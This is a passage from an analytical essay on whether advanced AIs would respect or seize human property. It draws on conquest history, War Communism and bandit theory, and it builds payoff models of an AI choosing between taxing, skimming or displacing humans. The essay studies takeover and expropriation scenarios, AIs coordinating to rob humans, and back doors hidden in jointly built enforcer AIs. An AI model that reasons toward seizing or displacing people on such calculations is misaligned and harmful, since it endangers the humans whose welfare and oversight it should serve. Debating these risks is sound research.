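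In the war that followed, from the mid-1820s to 1832, some 600 to 900 Aboriginal people and more than 200 colonists died. The government then removed nearly all the survivors from the Tasmanian mainland. About 220 ended up on Flinders Island, where disease and a low birth rate had reduced the community to 46 by 1847. Their society was destroyed, but people of Aboriginal Tasmanian descent are alive today.

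Assadi stresses how wide the gap was between the Tasmanians and the British. The sea had cut the Tasmanians off from Australia for roughly 12,000 years, and their small population gradually lost techniques its ancestors had known. He compares them to people of half a million years ago. That seems a considerable exaggeration, since some of the evidence for lost skills is disputed, as he acknowledges, and the Tasmanians fought the British effectively for years.

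His claim that there was nobody to negotiate with is doubtful too. It has some basis, since the University of Tasmania's *Frontier Conflict* describes tribes often divided by language, old enmities and internal borders. But Reynolds (2011), in *An Indelible Stain?*, quotes the colony's governor, George Arthur, writing in 1832 that it was "a fatal error" not to have made a treaty at the start, and that the Aboriginal people understood perfectly well what a treaty was. Three years later Arthur regretted that the colony had not compensated the chiefs. Reynolds allows that he may have been trying to impress humanitarian superiors in London, but Arthur also made efforts at treaty-making, which Higgins (2006) evaluates in a doctoral thesis. The fighting also ended through talks in 1830 and 1831, when the official George Augustus Robinson and a group of Aboriginal negotiators persuaded the remaining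 bands to surrender.

No single leader could make an agreement for all Aboriginal Tasmanians, so peace would have required many separate bargains. The colonists had little reason to negotiate them while they could occupy the land without doing so. They did not need Aboriginal labour, because sheep require few workers and the colony had convicts. They also could not have collected much tax from people who lived by hunting.

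Some colonists abducted Aboriginal women and children for domestic work and sexual abuse, and these abductions provoked many of the attacks that led to war. So being useful to the stronger side does not always protect people, even from being killed.

Resistance also made matters worse, and the settlers did not offer better terms in response. Aboriginal attacks on colonists averaged fewer than two a year up to 1823 and 18 a year from 1824 to 1826, and they more than doubled each year between 1825 and 1828. Many settlers came to believe they would be safe only if the Aboriginal people were gone, and they campaigned for more soldiers and for hostile tribes to be removed to the islands.

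### Testing the width of the gap

| Case | What the victors took | What they left | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico after 1521 | Sovereignty, treasure, tribute and labour | Some noble titles; part of Tlaxcala's land | Too few Spaniards to run the country; need for allies |
| Princely India | Sovereignty, and some states outright | The lands and titles of some princes until 1948 | Princes governed cheaply; fear of revolt |
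| North China from 1229 | Heavy taxes, some farmland, many people as slaves | Most farming communities | Yearly revenue, which local officials could collect |
| Cherokee in the 1830s | Their homeland | Land in Oklahoma | Settlers wanted the land; racism; weak policing |
| Tasmania, 1803–1835 | Nearly the whole island | A small community in exile | Sheep farmers wanted the land and had other labour |

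The extreme cases fit Assadi's hypothesis that expropriation increases with the gap between societies. India and Britain belonged to connected Eurasian societies that had traded for centuries, while Tasmania had been isolated for millennia. The cases in the middle fit less well. By the 1830s the Cherokee farmed like their white neighbours and had a similar government, so the gap between them and the Americans was probably narrower than the gap between the Aztecs and the Spanish. Yet the Cherokee lost their entire homeland, while Tlaxcala kept some of its land.

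The Mongols raise a different difficulty, because they were stronger on the battlefield but the people they had conquered were much better at administration and farming. If the Mongols had been as far ahead in everything as they were in war, they would have had no use for Yelü Chucai's tax collectors.

Assadi's other two conditions do not explain the Cherokee case either. The Cherokee government could negotiate and had done so, and its treaties gave the Cherokee at least the beginnings of a legal relationship with the United States. But a treaty between nations is much weaker than citizenship, which suggests that a shared legal order protects people only when they have a real place in it.

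A simpler explanation fits all five cases reasonably well. The victors mostly held back where they needed the conquered people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers or local rulers. They went furthest where they wanted the land and had their own people or animals to put on it. Begder's plan for north China was similar in this respect to what sheep farmers did in Tasmania, but the north Chinese, unlike the Tasmanians, produced an enormous taxable surplus.

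The two explanations are hard to separate completely because a wide technological gap often goes with a small taxable surplus. The Cherokee case is the best evidence for separating them, but it is only one case, and Assadi's account of it leaves out a good deal, including what the Cherokee did to keep their land. The five cases also came up in an argument about AI, so they are not a fair sample of conquests. The usefulness explanation is plausible and somewhat better supported than the gap hypothesis, but these cases don't establish it.

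### Would AIs need us, or only the land?

If the explanation is right, rentiers would be in a weak position in an economy where AIs do all the useful work. AIs would not need human labour, and a tax on people who produce nothing can only collect what they already own. AIs might still need human administrators for a while. The Spanish kept native rulers in Texcoco for about forty years after the conquest, and AIs might likewise work through existing governments and companies until they had something better.

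This suggests that restraint could be strong at first and weaken later. Good behaviour by AIs while they still depended on people would therefore be poor evidence of what they would do afterwards. Assadi's argument relies instead on AIs' fear of damaging a property system they use themselves, which the five conquests barely test. He told AXRP that, unlike a similar argument by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, his does not assume that AIs would want to hire humans for anything.

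AIs would probably want some of what humans own, such as minerals and sites for power stations and data centres. Assadi argues in general that a party that wants land can buy it. He also expects AIs to own most property eventually, simply by earning and investing more than people do. By then the remaining human share might be so small compared with their wealth that they could easily afford to pay for it or leave it alone. This is a real difference from a poor settler looking for a farm. But a party that can afford to buy land may still take it if that costs less. The United States could have paid the Cherokee for far more of their land than it did under either president's policy.

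Humans might also deter AIs from expropriating them by fighting back. Assadi notes that insurgents often seriously damage much stronger opponents, and that people could at least blow up some things AIs value. Filan adds that the more valuable those things are, the more there is to destroy, though AIs might also be much better at security. India and Tasmania suggest that the threat of violence can have opposite effects. After 1857 the British stopped annexing princely states, because they still wanted to govern and tax Indians. The colonists in Tasmania only wanted the Aboriginal people attacking them to be gone, and removed them. Humans who were both useless and dangerous to AIs would be closer to the position of the Aboriginal Tasmanians.

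Yelü Chucai's success shows that conquerors may also fail to notice when restraint would benefit them. A superintelligence should be better than Ögödei's generals at working out how much a living, productive population is worth to it, and equally good at recognizing if that population is worth nothing to it.

### Strangers and members of the same society

The best reply on Assadi's side is that he expects many kinds of AI to develop gradually inside organisations that also include people. In all five cases, two societies met as strangers, and one was already much stronger or soon became so. Assadi accepts that AIs would be more likely to expropriate humans if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly confronted ours.

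His reason is that AI abilities are uneven. People who excel at one mental task tend to be good at others. AI abilities also rise together, but in a different pattern, so a model can outdo nearly every programmer in a contest and still fail at something an ordinary office worker finds easy. AIs would therefore overtake humans at different tasks at different times. In the meantime they would work with people, sign contracts and, if the law allowed it, save money. When human labour became obsolete, the AIs' own wealth would be held under a property system descended from ours, so they would have no natural moment to start again without us.

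The colonists in Tasmania held nothing under Aboriginal law, so they lost nothing by ignoring it. An AI whose savings were in shares and land titles would hold them under our laws, and would have to distinguish its own claims from ours before it could safely cancel ours. This substantial difference weakens any direct inference from Tasmania to AI.

People have sometimes managed to make such distinctions. Assadi quotes Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who wrote the famous poem about failing to speak up for others. The first victims Niemöller ignored included German Jews, who had shared a legal system with their neighbours for generations and lost their property and then their lives. Assadi answers that the Holocaust came from irrational ideology, which is not what most writers on AI risk are worried about. That is a reasonable point about motive, but in making it he concedes that a shared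 legal system does not physically prevent one group from removing another from its protection.

So the reply depends on how closely AI and human property become entangled, and on how easily AIs can tell the two apart. If the same companies, courts and funds served both AIs and humans, an attack on human owners might cause losses throughout the economy. If AIs mostly traded with one another and humans held their wealth in separate accounts, the boundary would be as easy to draw as the one around the Cherokee nation. A gradual takeoff makes shared institutions more likely but does not guarantee them. Assadi still puts the chance of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not.

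## War Communism: what happened when property was abolished

The conquests barely tested Assadi's main argument, that AIs would spare human property because they relied on the same property system. His chief historical evidence comes from Russia, where between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took peasants' crops and suppressed private trade, policies later called War Communism. The economy collapsed. Assadi infers that any complex economy needs secure property, and that AIs running one would see this.

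Assadi told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells leading AI laboratories simulated tasks for training their models, so he has a commercial interest in the view that advanced AI can turn out well. His numbers are therefore worth checking, though this interest doesn't justify dismissing his argument.

### What the Bolsheviks took

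*Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) describes how the Bolsheviks nationalised property in stages. They began with the estates of the aristocracy and the land and treasures of the church. These officially became state property, but peasant communities took much of the land for themselves, often along with the enclosed farms of neighbours who had left the commune. The government nationalised the banks in January 1918, made foreign trade and the food trade state monopolies in April, and took over large-scale industry in June. By November 1920 it was nationalising workshops with one or two workers.

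The government began requisitioning grain in early summer 1918, and from 1919 it set a quota for each region. In principle the state took everything a village did not need for seed and its own food, and paid far below the market price. A peasant who sowed an extra field would lose the extra crop, so peasants sowed less. Officials first blamed the shortfall on richer peasants, the kulaks, and later held whole villages and regions responsible.

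Money also lost nearly all its value. By the summer of 1921 it took about 80,000 rubles to buy what one ruble had bought before the war. The Bolsheviks announced a partial return to markets, the New Economic Policy, in March 1921, when sailors at Kronstadt and peasants in Tambov were threatening a new civil war. Famine had already begun, and more than five million people may have died of hunger and disease.

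### Checking the figures

Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, reconstructed Russia's national income for each year from 1913 to 1928. The table gives output as a percentage of its 1913 level, within the borders of the later Soviet Union.

| Year | Farming | Large-scale industry | Small-scale industry | National income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 80 | 73 | 78 | 82 |
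| 1918 | 61 | 31 | 74 | 50 |
| 1919 | 53 | 17 | 49 | 43 |
| 1920 | 50 | 17 | 44 | 42 |
| 1921 | 45 | 16 | 49 | 38 |
| 1922 | 54 | 22 | 54 | 44 |

Assadi's figure of 80 percent is about right for large-scale industry, which produced 83 percent less in 1920 than in 1913. It is somewhat too high for industry as a whole, because output fell less in small workshops. Total industrial output fell by about 75 percent from 1913 and by about two-thirds from 1917, which is the fairer starting point for judging the Bolsheviks.

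His figure of 40 percent for the fall in grain is, if anything, too low. Total farm output fell by 37 percent between 1917 and 1920, but the grain harvest fell by slightly more than half. Markevich and Harrison are gloomier about these years than most earlier scholars, mainly because they correct the grain statistics differently, so 40 percent is still defensible.

### War or policy?

Russia had been fighting Germany for more than three years when the Bolsheviks took power, and its national income in 1917 was already 18 percent below the 1913 level. Germany then seized Ukraine, which had grown two-fifths of the 1913 grain harvest. Civil war and foreign intervention followed, and in 1921 unusually bad weather hit the central and eastern grain regions.

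The timing of the collapse suggests that policy was largely to blame. National income fell by 39 percent in 1918, before the heaviest fighting between the Red and White armies. Half of the decline in large-scale industry also came that year, when the state was taking it over. Markevich and Harrison conclude that confiscation and rule by decree caused more disruption than the fighting did.

But part of the 1918 fall in national income happened because the old army was dissolving, and soldiers' services count toward national income. By Markevich and Harrison's figures, this accounts for about a fifth of that year's drop. Factories that had made shells and uniforms presumably lost orders too, whoever owned them.

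Comparisons between provinces avoid this problem. Harrison and Markevich cite L. N. Litoshenko, who found that peasants cut their sowing between 1917 and 1919 by 20 percent in provinces with fighting and by 12 percent in provinces without. Silvana Malle's figures for part of the black-earth region in 1918 and 1919 show rye yields down by more than 30 percent where there was fighting and by more than 20 percent where there was none. By these figures, combat accounts for less than half of the damage to farming.

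Confiscation does not explain all of the rest. Peasants in quiet provinces also had almost nothing to buy, because industry had stopped making consumer goods. The historian Lars Lih points out that this had already removed their incentive to grow a surplus. Civil war can also ruin an economy without a programme like the Bolsheviks'. Output in the American Confederacy fell by half between 1861 and 1865, and Spain's fell by more than a quarter in the 1930s.

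War Communism probably deserves the blame for a large part of the collapse after 1917, but not for the whole 80 percent. Lenin later claimed that war had forced the policy on him, which would make the war responsible for the damage. But according to research by Christopher Read, Lenin believed in the spring of 1918 that the civil war was already over, and he recommended much the same measures anyway. The Bolsheviks also tightened the system in 1920, as the fighting died down. Harrison and Markevich think these policies were probably the first cause of the disruption, though they add that there is still no definitive study.

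It also matters whose property the Bolsheviks took. They did the clearest harm by taking crops from the peasants who grew them. Humans living on shares and land rents in an AI economy would be more like the aristocrats than these peasants, who kept farming the aristocrats' land after the aristocrats lost it.

The recovery supports the same conclusion. The New Economic Policy let peasants sell their crops again and brought back private trade and small private industry, but large-scale industry stayed mostly with the state. By 1927–28, large-scale industry was producing 18 percent more than in 1913. Income per head was still 3 percent below its prewar level and about a quarter below where the prewar trend would have put it. But the economy grew again once producers felt more secure, even though most of the old factory owners never got their factories back.

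So War Communism is good evidence that an economy collapses when producers cannot count on keeping what they make, but much weaker evidence that it collapses when one idle group's property is taken. Assadi needs a further argument to get from the first claim to the second.

### Who would be next?

That argument treats secure property as a focal point. If AIs seized human wealth, they would learn that any of them could be next. Assadi uses this to explain why the other forty-nine states don't take Alaska's wealth, although they could. He thinks other Americans' goodwill is part of the reason, but the larger part is that a seizure would make everyone else worry about their own property. There would also be less to buy, because people stop working and investing when they expect to lose the proceeds.

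None of this requires the AIs to like humans or share their values. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips. It would rebel only if it expected rebelling to get it more of them.

Assadi says he offers Alaska as a hypothetical, not as evidence. On AXRP, Filan doubted that it applies to AIs. Alaskans would fight back, they do useful work, and people in other states are in much the same position as they are. An AI might not see its own position as similar to that of idle and much less intelligent humans.

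The Bolshevik case gives Assadi some support, because the confiscation spread. Peasants who took over the estates soon began losing their own grain. But the fear of being next had not stopped them from joining the first seizures. Superintelligent AIs would presumably be better at predicting that confiscation would spread.

Hanson made a related argument about retirement in *Prefer Law to Values* in 2009, after a workshop where most of the experts thought it very important that future robots have the right values. His argument depends on robots keeping the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves. Assadi uses focal points to try to explain why robots would use the same law for both.

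One of Hanson's readers asked why engineers would not also give robots other good values if they can make them value obedience to the law. Assadi answers a similar question by saying that the first AIs will probably be easy to align, but later generations may drift from what their makers intended. He wants property law to protect people by then.

### When seizure would pay

A simple calculation shows how strong the fear of being next would have to be. Suppose humans hold a share *h* of all wealth and *n* equally rich AIs hold the rest, so that each AI has (1 − *h*)/*n*. If the AIs take everything humans own and split it equally, each has 1/*n*. Suppose the seizure also adds a chance *q* that an AI later loses everything. A risk-neutral AI, meaning one that cares only about its average outcome, then compares

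(1 − *q*)/*n* with (1 − *h*)/*n*,

and it gains only if *q* is less than *h*.

If humans hold 10 percent of the wealth, seizing it raises each AI's wealth by 11 percent, which is profitable on average if *q*, the chance of later ruin, is under 10 percent. At a *q* of 5 percent, the AI gains about 6 percent on average, and at 20 percent it loses 11 percent. If humans held only 0.1 percent, a 1 in 500 chance of later ruin would deter the AIs. By this reasoning, people become safer as their share shrinks, as long as *q* does not shrink with it. But *q* might shrink too, because how AIs treat a tiny, helpless group may be a poor guide to how they would treat each other.

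The calculation leaves out damage to the economy. If seizure destroyed a fraction *c* of all wealth, the AIs would gain only if (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*) were greater than 1 − *h*. With *h* at 10 percent, losing a tenth of all wealth would cancel the gain even if the AIs never robbed one another. Russia lost far more, but largely because producers gave up, and AIs would do the same only if they felt threatened.

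The AI's attitudes to risk and time matter too. An AI that disliked risk would hold back at a lower *q*. One that expected its owners to shut it down within a year might not care about losing its savings ten years from now.

A more serious problem is that the AIs here act together and share equally. Suppose one AI out of a hundred took the humans' entire 10 percent for itself. Its share of the world's wealth would rise from 0.9 to 10.9 percent, so it would gain on average unless its chance of losing everything was above about 92 percent. And if a joint seizure was going ahead, an AI that stood aside would face much of the same insecurity afterwards without a share of the gains. So Assadi's argument works only if AIs are willing to stop one another as well as hold back themselves.

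Most of the objections to Assadi are, in effect, reasons to think that *q* would be small.

### Drawing the line at usefulness

Filan's main objection on AXRP is that AIs could distinguish between those who do useful work and those who do none. They could rob humans and still respect the property of working AIs, so those AIs would have no reason to worry.

In reply, Assadi imagines three grades of AI, with humans below them all. The weakest grade still does useful work, but newer models will eventually make it obsolete. Those AIs will then live on their savings, as the humans do. A rule that anyone who does not work may lose everything is bad for anyone who expects to stop working.

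This assumes that AI keeps improving after it has overtaken humans. Filan finds that plausible, but suggests that AIs might eventually reach a physical limit and no longer be threatened by newer models. Assadi answers that changes in social organisation, or even in fashion, could still put some of them out of work.

He also argues that AIs that were safe themselves would depend on others that were not. Filan imagines an economy in which the best AIs do 60 percent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 percent and humans do none. If the best AIs robbed the humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. Filan points out that the best AIs could instead kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the freed computers, which human conquerors cannot do. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could wreck those computers first, and that simple, repetitive jobs might always go to small, cheap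 models. Both consider hardware security an open question.

Upgrades are a bigger problem for Assadi. An AI that could keep its job and savings through every new version would have no reason to fear obsolescence. Assadi asks why people could not upgrade themselves too. Filan replies that engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas brains did not evolve to be. Filan's argument seems stronger. Much then depends on whether AIs would see newer models as rivals or as later versions of themselves.

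The Bolsheviks also started by seizing property from people they considered idle or parasitic, then widened their targets. They went from landlords and bankers to kulaks, then to ordinary villages and tiny workshops. One reason is that the early seizures brought in little, while the government still had cities and an army to feed. AIs in a fast-growing economy might never face such shortages, so they might not go beyond their first targets.

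### Why taking eggs makes nobody a thief

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could respect one another's property without respecting anyone else's. Other AIs would not consider an AI a thief for robbing humans, they argue, just as a farmer is not considered a thief for taking from his hens. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, they expect all AIs to prefer this arrangement to pretending that slow, stupid primates own nearly everything.

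Assadi replies, following the writer Katja Grace, that the main reason people don't trade with animals is that people can't make them an offer. Ants could clean the insides of pipes if they understood instructions and wages. Humans, unlike ants, understand trade. They might not understand everything the AIs did with one another, but an ice-cream seller doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure either, and his property is still safe.

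This shows that AIs could deal with humans, but not that they would lose much by refusing to. The ice-cream seller is also a citizen, and if Amazon robbed him, other small traders would see themselves in his place. Something similar happened after 1918, when Soviet Russia repudiated the $4.5 billion that its predecessors had borrowed during the war, nearly all of it from Britain and France. According to Harrison and Markevich, the dispute lasted until 1987, when the Soviet Union made a token repayment on returning to the international bond market, where lenders had every reason to identify with the victims.

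On AXRP, Filan tested this argument with the example of pigs. If people feared that AIs would copy how humans treat weaker creatures, they might stop killing pigs, but they haven't. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about future AIs, whereas AIs will know that more capable ones are coming. He added that animals follow no rule against killing, so there is nothing to reciprocate. Filan has the impression that even most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarian. These people do expect more powerful minds, and that has apparently not changed how most of them treat weaker ones. This is only an informal test, though, and they may doubt that AIs will care what they ate.

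### AIs that can check one another

When a thief robs someone, other people worry that they will be next because they cannot see what the thief intends. AIs might be able to see each other's intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs could inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that their honesty was easy to verify. Two AIs could also supervise the building of a third that both trusted to represent their joint interests. Humans could not join such a deal, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one built to cheat them.

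Filan also suggests high-quality simulation. Assadi agrees it would be useful, since someone choosing a business partner could simulate the candidate in a thousand situations and see whether he committed fraud.

Assadi answers that intelligence alone does not remove the two main obstacles to bargaining. One is private information, because a party that reveals its true strength can lose its advantage. The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot guarantee that it will keep the deal later. He notes that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so exchanging their code would resolve little. A jointly built enforcer, which he calls a treaty bot, could contain a back door hidden by one party, and weaker parties might lack the skill to inspect the bot.

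These are good reasons to doubt that AIs will coordinate perfectly, but the objection doesn't require perfect coordination. In the earlier example, inspection would only have to bring *q* below 10 percent. AIs would not have to prove that they were honest with everyone, only that they robbed only humans. If humans held a thousandth of all wealth, inspection would have to be far more reliable, and Assadi's doubts would be more serious.

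### How much time there would be

A single dominant AI would have nobody to fear and would not need anyone else's trust. Assadi accepts this, and told the AXRP podcast that property rights cannot solve the problem. He said the possibility of such an AI accounts for a large part of the risk he still sees if AIs are given property rights. Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that one AI will dominate, though they call the question hard to judge.

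Assadi's confidence therefore depends on his estimate that there is only a 5 to 10 percent chance of an explosion driven by AI improving its own software. He has little data to support that estimate. Assadi says the most reliable estimate of r, which measures how much software improves with research effort, comes from work on the chess program Stockfish and is also the lowest. Results in other fields vary widely. Soybean research falls below the threshold for an explosion, while estimates for semiconductors are two and a half to five times above it.

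By late 2026 researchers were still divided over how much AI could speed up AI research. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, from Noahpinion, summarises both sides. Ramez Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process and that each further gain will need much more computing power and money. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. On the other side, the evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration in the company's progress. Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

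Forecasters disagree about dates as well. Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize, where Assadi works, has argued publicly for long timelines.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has long put the chance of AI with roughly human-level abilities by 2028 at about 50 percent. This does not directly contradict Assadi, because Legg is forecasting when such systems will arrive, not how quickly they would then outpace people. But an early arrival would give AIs less time to become part of human institutions before they could do without those institutions.

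Assadi's argument depends on that period being fairly long. Filan described a few decades in which AIs work alongside people and join their property system, and Assadi agreed that this was what he had in mind. Laws would also have to change early in that period to let AIs own property, because an AI that cannot own anything has no savings to lose. Assadi thinks it makes no sense to give property to current models, which lack lasting goals of their own, so the process he relies on has not yet begun.

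## Why some plunderers became tax-collecting rulers

Unlike Assadi's argument, which requires many AIs with reason to fear one another, Thompson's would hold even for a single AI with nobody to fear. The Mongols decided in north China that they could collect more by taxing people every year than by robbing them once. The same might be true for such an AI, which would then have a selfish reason to leave people enough to live and work on. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that most governments of large populations began with plunderers who turned to taxation for this reason.

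### Roving and stationary bandits

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China, taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money. Yet most people under one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently much preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, who robbed a place and soon left. Olson wondered why people would prefer a thief who stayed.

Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything he can, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People then grow little, as Russian peasants did under requisitioning, and soon there is little to steal. A bandit can do better if he settles down, keeps other thieves out and takes only part of each harvest, because people will plant again and he can tax the next harvest too. This "stationary bandit" also gains from protecting his subjects' lives and paying for public works that make them richer. If he collects a third of all income,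 he gains from spending another dollar on public works as long as it adds more than three dollars to the country's income.

Olson calls this stake in a whole territory's output an encompassing interest. It limits what the ruler takes, but he still raises taxes until any further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce his revenue. Olson compares him to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle, in contrast to a wolf that preys on elk. Ranchers also slaughter their cattle, though, and they sell the whole herd if growing wheat on the land would earn more.

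The ruler's restraint also depends on how long he expects to rule. If he cares only about the next year, he gains by seizing anything that would yield less in tax that year than it is worth. At the extreme, he becomes a roving bandit again. Olson thinks this is why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life. An absolute ruler can promise never to confiscate anything, but no court can enforce the promise. Olson knows of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who always respected their subjects' property. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to live on shares for centuries under an all-powerful AI, although an AI that did not age might avoid the succession crises that made many rulers short-sighted.

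### Warlords in China and rebels in Congo

*The Demand and Supply of Protection* (Yu, Chen and Lai, 2017) argues that Olson got the story of Feng and White Wolf largely wrong. Feng fought White Wolf in 1914 as an officer of the government in Peking, several years before he became a warlord. His troops fired 200,000 rounds and inflicted only 200 casualties. Later he moved around too much to tax any one place for long. In 1921 he was so short of money that he had trouble feeding his men, and he stopped a train and took the government revenue it was carrying.

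Yu and colleagues add that historians tend to think the warlords damaged the economy, with a partial exception for Manchuria. But *Do “stationary Bandits” Promote Economic Growth?* reports that Chinese counties with a warlord's garrison grew faster between 1916 and 1927 than counties without one. The results were similar when the study used the locations of earlier imperial garrisons to check whether warlords had simply picked more promising counties. Both views could be right, because a garrison might protect its own county while wars between warlords made the whole country poorer. Fighting between rival AIs might do similar damage, even if each AI gained from the prosperity of the people it ruled.

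Eastern Congo provides a better test, because armed groups there changed from one kind of bandit to the other within a few years. For *On the Origins of the State* (2018), Sánchez de la Sierra assembled a yearly record of armed groups in 650 locations. In 2000 the price of coltan, a bulky ore used in electronics, jumped from $90 to $590 a kilogram. In response, armed groups settled at the mines, taxed the ore and protected the sites. Gold is easy to hide, so when its price rose some years later, they settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings and made people buy work permits. Households became better off if the group was a local militia or part of the Congolese army, but not if it came from outside. Thompson's AI, which gives human welfare no weight, seems closer to the outsiders.

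Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024), in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, studied tax collectors who became plunderers. In 2009 the Congolese army drove the FDLR, a rebel group, out of villages it had been taxing. The rebels survived in the surrounding forest, and the army was too weak to protect the villages. For the next four or five years, the rebels raided the people they used to tax. In those villages, the yearly chance of a kidnapping rose by 24 percentage points, of rape by 18 and of plunder by 10. The average village's yearly tax fell from $17,902 to $10,620, and the money now went informally to state officers.

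The rebels avoided villages where soldiers were staying and used informants to find out who had something worth stealing, which suggests they were not taking revenge or trying to regain territory. One villager explained that armed men who do not control a village for long have "nothing for them to save". The rebels had also lost their income, so need may explain some of the thefts. Even so, this is strong evidence for Olson's claim about time horizons. It also suggests that if an AI already lives off part of the economy, taking away its future income without disabling it could make it more destructive.

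The theory is weaker where rulers want something other than revenue. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that much of Olson's argument treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and cites Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Both caused famines that killed millions of the people they taxed. Olson thinks his theory covers communist rulers too, and notes that Stalin's system extracted a larger share of output for the ruler's own purposes than any other kind of regime had. That may be true, but a ruler can extract a large share of output and still waste the population that produces it. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might fit the theory better than Stalin did, because it would have no ideology or personal enemies to distract it.

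### Caravans that paid in advance

Stationary bandits limit what they take because they expect to return. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) describes people who managed to trade with stronger strangers who might never return. In the later nineteenth century, caravans of middlemen, typically 70 or 80 people, travelled between the Angolan coast and the interior of west central Africa to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. The middlemen carried guns, which the villagers could get only from them, so the villagers could not outfight them. The villagers could not run away either, and after a raid the middlemen could flee to the coast.

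If the villagers had stored ivory and rubber, a caravan could have seized them. If they gathered only what they needed themselves, neither a raid nor ordinary trade was worth the journey. Traders solved this problem with credit. A trader handed over cloth, tobacco or alcohol first, and the villagers then collected the goods they owed him, sometimes over several years. They had usually consumed his payment by the time he came back, so he could not seize it. He also needed them alive and well to get the goods they owed, so he had reason to protect them from other caravans.

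Leeson relies on the reports of about twenty European travellers, which cannot show how common raids were. But the timing fits his explanation. References to this kind of credit are rare before 1850 and common afterwards, as ivory, rubber and wax replaced slaves in Angola's trade. Villagers could leave rubber in the forest until someone had paid for it, but they could not put themselves out of slavers' reach. Communities that held their wealth in slaves and livestock had a similar problem, and impatient caravans still plundered them. Leeson thinks these communities recovered some of the loss by charging peaceful traders tribute.

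So credit protected future production much better than it protected people or existing wealth. This matters for rentiers because their land, buildings and shares in a working company are existing wealth, like cattle, rather than future production, like rubber still in the forest. Stronger parties can also force people to produce. From the 1890s, officials and companies in the Congo Free State took hostages to make villagers gather wild rubber, one of the goods that Leeson's villagers had sold on credit.

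### Thompson's model

Thompson combines these theories in a model of a misaligned superintelligence. He starts with the zinc game, in which the AI buys from humans because they can credibly threaten to punish theft, and then weakens the humans' position in stages.

In the next version the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, and people can move some of their zinc production into a rival's territory. If the AI steals everything, it gets S now and only a smaller amount, s, in each later period, because people have left. It can also skim, taking a moderate T every period and leaving enough for people to stay. The choice depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of income next period. Stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ) and skimming is worth T/(1 − δ), so the AI skims if

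δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is zero, the AI skims as long as δ is at least 0.7, meaning that it values next year's income at least 70 percent as much as this year's.

This protection works only if people have somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that a rival would take less, perhaps because it has less use for zinc or is more benevolent. People who move must leave their mines and farmland behind, and rivals might collude. Olson mentions a finding that the earliest states arose mainly on farmland enclosed by deserts, mountains or coasts, where a defeated tribe had few places to flee. If AIs controlled the whole Earth, nobody would have anywhere better to flee either.

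Olson's account of England after 1689 is more hopeful. No group could overpower the others, and the groups were too mixed together to divide the country between them, so they settled for a parliament, independent courts and secure property. Evenly matched AIs might reach a similar settlement. But people outside the English settlement gained the vote only gradually, because those who had it profited from dealing with them and because those left out could cause trouble if refused. Humans might likewise need to be profitable to deal with, or able to cause trouble, to be included in a settlement among AIs.

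Thompson then considers a dominant AI with no rivals. It can take whatever it likes, but if it takes everything, people lose their reason to produce and its later income falls from T to s. The same inequality applies, so a patient AI taxes. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers favour designing AIs to care only about the near future, to make them less likely to seek power. Thompson warns against this because a powerful AI with that design would have more reason to take everything at once.

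In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond as Leeson's villagers did, by producing only enough to live on until the AI pays them in advance. The AI pays if it is patient enough. For example, if buying the zinc is worth 10 to it and ignoring humans is worth 8, its discount factor for the waiting period must be at least 0.8. Otherwise it ignores people, and they have very little. Thompson says people become worse off with each version, but by his own payoffs, they do better when the AI pays them in advance than when the dominant AI taxes them.

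He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

### When machines could use the land

In all these games, the AI gets what it wants from humans' output, and stealing from them reduces its later income. The second assumption fails if the AI itself has a good use for the land and energy that people depend on.

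Suppose human output is 100 a period, the AI taxes it at 30 percent, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Taxing forever is worth 30/(1 − 0.95), or 600. Seizing everything once is worth only 100, because people produce nothing afterward, so the AI taxes, as Thompson predicts.

Now suppose that machines on the same land, using the same energy, would yield 50 a period to the AI from the next period on. If it seizes everything and displaces the humans, it gets

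100 + (0.95 × 50)/(1 − 0.95) = 1,050,

less the cost of displacing them. That beats taxing unless the cost is more than 450, which is fifteen periods' tax revenue.

The machines in this example produce half as much as the people did, but the AI gets more from them because it keeps all of their output and only 30 percent of the people's. The table shows how the result changes with the machines' yield.

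| Machines' yield per period | Value of displacing humans, before costs | Cost needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | None; taxing is better |
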